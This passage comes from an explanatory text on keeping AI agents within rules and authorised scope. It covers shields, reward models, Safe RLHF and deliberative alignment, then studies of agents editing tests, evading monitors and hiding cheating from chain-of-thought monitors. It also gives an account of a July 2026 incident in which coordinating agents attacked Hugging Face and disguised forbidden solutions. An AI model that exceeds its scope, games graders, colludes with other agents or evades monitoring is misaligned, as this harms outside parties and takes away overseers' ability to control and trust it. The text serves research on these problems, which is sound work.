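Besanson tested the effect of such errors in *SARC*, a system that checks constraints before, during and after each action and refers some decisions to people. In a simulated purchasing task with 50 random seeds, the system executed no forbidden actions when its checks were exact. When Besanson made the checks or their enforcement unreliable, violations grew with those errors, not with the number of opportunities to break a rule. Besanson states that *SARC* does not guarantee safety, since a check that overlooks a class of harmful actions will let them all through.

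When a shield is imperfect, a policy that rarely attempts forbidden moves still reduces the risk. Suppose the shield misses one forbidden move in 1,000, at random. If the robot attempts such a move on 2% of trips, it enters the closed area about once in 50,000 trips. If it attempts one on every trip, as it might after training in which blocked moves carried no penalty, it enters about once in 1,000. Punishing blocked attempts during training reduces this risk, although the policy then encodes the rule as a penalty again, to be weighed against other rewards.

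### Norms that depend on cause and intent

Many rules don't correspond to a list of squares or actions at all. Ashton, a computer scientist, sorted laws by what a program would need in order to decide whether an agent had broken them:

| What the law restricts | Example | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| A state | driving above 30 mph in a town | the current state |
| Causing a state | trading software that creates disorderly markets | a model of cause and effect |
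| A course of conduct | careless driving | a record of past actions |
| Steps towards an offence | attempted murder | a prediction of what would follow |
| Acting with a purpose | placing market orders with intent to cancel them | the agent's policy, and perhaps its rewards or values |

The rule in the last row is the hardest for a shield to enforce. Two trading programs might place the same order and cancel it a second later, one because prices had moved and the other because it had planned to cancel from the start. Their actions are the same, but US law forbids only the second, as spoofing.

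Ashton proposes that an agent directly intends a state if its action foreseeably causes that state and the agent desires it. A value function might show what an agent desires, but the CoinRun agents' value function didn't match what their policy pursued. Ashton also points out that a model-free agent doesn't explicitly expect any outcome, so it's unclear what it could foresee.

Some offences require only that the outcome was foreseeable to an outside observer. A program with a good model of the environment could check for these offences without examining the agent's values. Baum and colleagues mention other norms that people have to interpret case by case, such as those against misleading framing and some forms of manipulation. They accept that for these norms, designers may have to rely on something like a disposition in the policy, with continued oversight.

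### The cost of blocking

A barrier may reduce performance even when it can recognise the forbidden action. The robot's edge route returns 5 before penalties and the long route 2, so the hospital loses 3 per trip if a shield rules out every slip. If the model overestimates the risk, the shield also blocks harmless moves. Baum and colleagues expect companies under competitive pressure to cut such losses first, so they want regulators to require barriers for core norms rather than leave them voluntary.

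They also want every agent to have a legitimate way to stop and hand a decision back. If the shield blocks every route to the ward, the robot can call a porter. The delivery arrives late, and staff learn that the floor plan leaves no permitted route.

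## A worked case in language-model agents: staying within authorised scope

The rules so far had boundaries that someone could draw on a floor plan. Companies usually give language-model agents a looser rule, which is to act only within the scope of the task. A language-model agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it run commands, edit files and send messages. Its scope is whatever the person assigning the task has authorised it to do.

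Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a failing program and lets it change the files in one folder. The agent traces the fault to a settings file outside that folder. It can stop and report this, or change the file and finish the repair. The company wants it to stop, although the instruction never mentioned settings files.

### How judgements become a reward

Nobody can list every out-of-scope action for every task, so developers train a reward model on comparisons. A judge, either a person or another language model, picks the better of two records of the same task, and the reward model learns to give each record $y$ a score $r(y)$ that predicts these choices. The usual formula is

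$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

If judges prefer stopping to finishing in 75% of comparisons, the fitted score for stopping is higher by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1.

The score depends on what the judges see. If they read only the agent's closing message, they may prefer "the program now works" to "I could not finish". If they prefer the out-of-scope repair 80% of the time, the score for stopping is about 1.4 lower than the score for the repair, even though the judges' instructions still contain the rule about scope.

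Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers usually also penalise the policy for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$, using the KL divergence described earlier. If $\beta$ is the weight on that penalty, the best policy is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the starting model stops 90% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.5. The last row of the table adds a reward of 2 for a program that passes an automatic test:

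| What produces the reward | Score for stopping minus score for finishing | Out-of-scope repairs after training |
|---|---|---|
| Judges who see the whole record | 1.1 | 1.2% |
| Judges who see only the closing message | −1.4 | 64% |
| Judges who see the whole record, plus the test | −0.9 | 40% |

In the last row, the judges still favour stopping as strongly as before, but the reward for a working program outweighs their preference.

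The starting model already makes the out-of-scope repair one time in ten, so training doesn't have to introduce it. Du and colleagues found something similar with 29 mathematics problems that a small model answered wrongly before reinforcement learning and correctly afterwards. The original model had a 23.5% chance of solving one of these problems in a single attempt, and it solved each of them at least once in 64 attempts. In that experiment, reinforcement learning mainly made existing solutions more frequent. An occasional shortcut can become more frequent in the same way if it earns reward.

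### Counting harm separately

A single comparison forces the judge to weigh usefulness against the rule. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *Safe RLHF*, a method for training language models to be helpful without being harmful. They ask judges separately which answer is more helpful and which is more harmful. The helpfulness judgements train a reward model, and the harmfulness judgements train a cost model. Training maximises the reward while keeping the average cost under a limit, using a multiplier that rises and falls as in the earlier constrained problems.

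The same method could be applied to scope. A judge could rate the out-of-scope repair as more useful and separately record that it broke the rule. The company could allow out-of-scope changes on at most 1% of tasks like this one. If finishing earns 2 more reward than stopping, the multiplier settles at about 3.2 for the same starting model and $\beta$.

Baum and colleagues point out that this multiplier is still a penalty that enough reward can outweigh. Suppose the trained agent is given a task on which finishing is worth 5 more than stopping, and training included no such task. If the agent's behaviour follows the formula, it goes out of scope 80% of the time. The 1% budget was accurate for the training tasks, but it doesn't limit how often the agent goes out of scope on this one.

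### Training a model to reason about a written rule

Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) use a written specification more directly in *Deliberative Alignment*, a method developed at OpenAI. It works in four steps:

1. Developers give a model a request together with the relevant part of the specification. The model writes out its reasoning, which refers to the rules, and then an answer.
2. A second model, which also has the specification, scores the results, and developers keep the good ones.
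3. Developers remove the specification from the prompt and train the model to reproduce the reasoning and the answer without it.
4. In a round of reinforcement learning, a judge model with access to the specification rewards good answers. The judge doesn't see the reasoning.

After this training, the model can recall a rule and apply it to a request without the text in its prompt. In the repair task, it might reason that permission to change one folder does not extend to the settings file. This is an advantage over a cost score, which gives the model only a number after it acts, with no explanation of what was wrong.

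Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested training of this kind against covert actions, such as hiding information from a user. According to Baum and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions in 13.0% of cases before the training and 0.4% afterwards, across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks. Some serious failures remained. The model also wrote that it might be in a test more often, in 4.5% of cases compared with 2.3% before. The researchers found evidence that recognising a test reduces covert behaviour, so part of the improvement could come from the model noticing more tests. A separate training run for capabilities alone raised the rate of such statements from 2% to more than 20%, so the anti-scheming training isn't the only possible cause.

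### Whether a written text makes the rule explicit

People can read a specification, edit it and argue over its wording. *Claude's Constitution* is a public example that describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models. Anthropic treats it as the final authority on that subject, uses it in training, and says that its content directly shapes the models' behaviour.

An explicit constraint, as defined earlier, is stored separately from the agent's learned parameters. Whether a written rule meets that definition depends on where the text is when the agent acts:

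| Method | Where people can read the rule | Effect of editing it after training |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | instructions to judges, and the cost limit | none until developers retrain the model |
| Deliberative alignment | the specification used in training | none until developers retrain the model |
| Instructions in the prompt | the prompt | may change behaviour at once |

The running agent has an explicit rule only in the last row. The company can add "report faults outside this folder and do not repair them" to the prompt, and the agent may behave differently on the next task. A developer who uses deliberative alignment can also put the specification in the prompt.

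Even then, the rule is explicit in the prompt, but the agent's tendency to obey it is implicit. As Baum and colleagues argue, the prompt is only an input, and learned parameters determine what the policy does with it. An auditor can therefore read the prompt to learn what the company asked for, but needs other evidence to learn whether the agent complies.

The agent may also be able to change the text. Long tasks can exceed the text a model can process at once, so agents write summaries of their work and continue from those. Baum and colleagues cite an OpenAI report from September 2026 about an unreleased model whose summaries occasionally included instructions to ignore the developer's messages. In another case, the instance that continued the task followed restrictions that an earlier summary had introduced. OpenAI found no reward advantage in this and suspected a bug. A company that wants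 the scope rule to stay in the prompt has to keep it in a part that the agent can't rewrite.

### Teaching the reasons for a rule

The best evidence that written principles can influence behaviour beyond the trained cases comes from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop models from taking harmful actions in three fictional situations, where a model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action in 22% of runs on average.

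The researchers first generated tens of thousands of similar situations and trained the model on about 10,000 responses that avoided the harmful action. This reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated responses with extra instructions in the prompt, for example to respect established rules and leave important decisions to people, and removed those instructions before training. The new responses more often discussed the ethical reasons for the choice. The results were:

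| Added training data | Size in tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Responses that avoid the harmful action | 30 million | 15% |
| Responses that also discuss the reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More responses that discuss the reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the most informative because its training data included no example of the model itself refusing a harmful action. A user faced the dilemma, and the model only gave advice. The quality of that advice mattered a great deal. Before training, the researchers had a model rewrite each response to fit the relevant part of the constitution. When they skipped this step, the rate was 19%.

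In other experiments, the researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Training on a large set of this material reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Further reinforcement learning for harmlessness did not undo the benefit.

The work also shows how such a rule can depend on the wrong feature. Claude Sonnet 4 took harmful actions more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so some of its good behaviour depended on the name, much as the small robot's depended on red floors. The researchers think Claude 4 models behaved badly in these tests because nearly all their earlier harmlessness training used conversations without tools. Adding tool descriptions to those conversations made training more effective, even though the tools were useless for the requests.

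For the repair agent, these results suggest explaining why scope matters and showing how the reasons apply in many settings, since a list of forbidden files would cover fewer cases. But a rate of 1% in three situations doesn't measure how often an agent exceeds its scope in ordinary work. Kutasov and colleagues also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when training tasks reward it.

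### When leaving the scope earns reward

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses programming tasks that deliberately reward cheating, as training tasks can do by accident. In one kind, the agent has to rewrite a software library without using the original, which is installed on the same machine. Calling the original is the easiest way to produce correct results. In another kind, the agent can see the tests that determine its reward, and in half of those tasks it can edit them. The comparison tasks restore the original tests before grading, so any edits don't affect the reward.

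Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2026) measured how often models take such opportunities. Their benchmark, *ImpossibleBench*, consists of coding tasks in which the written specification contradicts the tests. For example, the specification might ask for a function that adds two numbers, while a test expects 2 + 2 to give 5. An agent that follows the specification must fail that test, so every pass counts as a violation, and researchers can count violations without judging intentions or reading the code.

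According to Baum and colleagues' summary, leading models frequently passed the tests by breaking the specification, and stronger models generally did so more often. Some edited or deleted the tests, while others changed what an operator such as "equals" does. How often this happened depended on whether the model could access the tests and whether it could try again after receiving feedback. A company can therefore reduce violations by changing the task, without changing the model.

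Schmotz, Prinzhorn and colleagues (2026) gave ten commercially available agents ordinary tasks that required an operation that a monitoring program prohibited. Whenever an agent stopped, the researchers told it to continue. Every agent tried to evade the monitor on at least some tasks, and nine succeeded at least once. The highest success rate was 88% of tasks, and evasion generally increased when agents did more reasoning. The instruction to continue left agents without an accepted way to give up, so the figures don't show how often they would evade a monitor if reporting the obstacle counted as a good result.

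These experiments don't show whether rewarding one kind of violation weakens other rules. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model on tasks in which cheating earned reward, then gave it harmful requests that earlier training had taught it to refuse. When a visible grader rewarded answering, the model answered 29% of the requests, compared with 0.7% before the reinforcement learning. In its written reasoning, the model acknowledged that it should refuse but gave priority to satisfying the grader.

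The trained model looked as well behaved as the original on a broad automated audit. It misbehaved only where a grader or a reward was prominent, so an auditor who left graders out of the test would have missed the change. When the model was told that a classifier would review its work, its rate of concealed cheating rose from 4% to 19%. In some of its reasoning, the model compared the gain from cheating with the chance of detection.

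The study deliberately produced a badly behaved model, so 29% isn't an estimate for commercial models. But the change does not seem limited to one set of tasks. Højmark and colleagues also tested models trained to cheat at coding and found that they followed a grader's supposed wishes more closely across several kinds of evaluation. The documents used in that test never mentioned the cheating methods from training, so the researchers think the models had learned a broad tendency to satisfy graders as well as particular tricks. They suggest repeating the measurement during training as an early warning.

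### Why a recognised limit did not bind in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of computer security skills. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The most detailed public account of their reasoning is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning.

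Under their instructions, the agents could use only one specified weakness in the program they were testing, and would fail if they used any other approach. Many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope, and some wrote that it was unethical, but writing this rarely changed what they did. METR's evidence suggests several reasons.

ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the program cannot be attacked through the specified weakness. About 95% of the agents involved came from a research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent. Most of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had an impossible task, so they could not succeed within their scope. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Baum and colleagues note that a few agents considered alerting people but did not, partly because they saw no way to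 do so.

The agents also believed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their actions to check whether they had used the permitted weakness, as the rule required. OpenAI had not set up this check. Much of the agents' work went into making a forbidden solution look permitted, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. At least 20% expressed clear interest in tampering with their records. The instruction had linked the rule to failing the test, and the agents' plans were mostly about avoiding that failure.

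Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages and began giving each other assignments. METR found that agents also joined the attack because they thought it would help the group's research and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. An agent might therefore have treated a message from another agent as an instruction, although other agents had no authority to widen its scope.

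Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own task but would give the group useful information. This looks more like loyalty to a shared project than the pursuit of their own scores. However, the agents that recruited volunteers often chose ones that had little budget left or had already spoiled their chance of passing, so many volunteers had little to lose.

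Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it. These agents had already found an unauthorised channel, usually while looking for a way to cheat, so they were not typical of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. The research model's persistence cannot fully explain the attack, because about 5% of the agents involved were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI offers to the public. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity for this test.

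METR did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, and it could not run the research model. So the evidence shows how agents reasoned about the limit, but not which part of training made them reason that way. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved, search the training data for similar incidents, and ideally retrain the models with parts of that data removed. Retraining without the tasks that reward collaboration, for example, would test whether those tasks contributed to the attack.

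OpenAI published its own technical report in the same week. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Barriers outside the policy are still useful, but in July the agents treated the barriers around them as more obstacles to the task.

### Tests of OpenAI's next model

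In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described the company's preparations for releasing GPT-6 Astra. Its evidence included tests with honeypots, which are unauthorised targets that testers place within an agent's reach. Baum and colleagues report that OpenAI's newest model did not try to attack targets that its predecessor had attacked in 56% of tests when run without its usual safeguards.

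This is a large improvement on a test of exactly the right rule. As in any behavioural test, however, the agent may recognise a honeypot and hold back. Recognition may also make an agent more willing to attack. In a simulated evaluation by Qi and colleagues, commercial models attacked out-of-scope targets only after reasoning that the targets were not real. A test may therefore understate or overstate how readily an agent would attack a real company. OpenAI's result also applies only to the version it tested, because further training can change the parameters that determine whether a model follows the rule.

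### What written reasoning shows an inspector

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. For the repair agent, this text could show whether the agent didn't realise the settings file was out of bounds or knew and went ahead. The file changes would be the same in both cases, but the first calls for clearer instructions, which may not solve the second. Without the agents' reasoning, investigators of the July incident could not have told that the agents had recognised the limit.

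Written reasoning can also show what a decision depends on. Before Claude Opus 4 acted in their blackmail scenario, Lynch and colleagues asked it to assess whether it was in a test. According to Baum and colleagues, the model blackmailed in 55.1% of runs in which it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of runs in which it concluded that it was a test. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that training checkpoints of several leading models explicitly reasoned about what their grader wanted. An inspector who finds such passages can tell which conditions to vary in the next test.

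The absence of such passages is much weaker evidence. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) rewarded an agent for reasoning that a monitor did not flag. The agent's behaviour improved under light training pressure, but under heavy pressure it kept cheating and its reasoning no longer showed this. Suppose that an agent breaks its scope in 100 runs and that the violation is visible in its reasoning in 80 of them. If training reduces the 80 to 10 but leaves the violations at 100, developers who count only the monitor's alarms would see a fall of seven-eighths and report a great improvement.

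The same can happen without direct training on the text. Baum and colleagues warn that developers who use a monitor only to choose among a model's outputs also select for reasoning that passes the monitor. In the July records, agents went to great lengths to disguise their actions but seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, although a scorer with the full record could have read both. This may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. METR suggests that training may have left the agents unconcerned about scorers reading their reasoning.

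Even candid reasoning is hard to inspect when there is so much of it. Most of the July records were long, often millions of tokens each, so the investigators delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind some of the agents in the incident. They spent the equivalent of about $400,000 on this analysis. They found that the model made errors and often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change with a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent reviewing the case suggested that this was less worrying than it seemed, partly because the other agents had approved the change.
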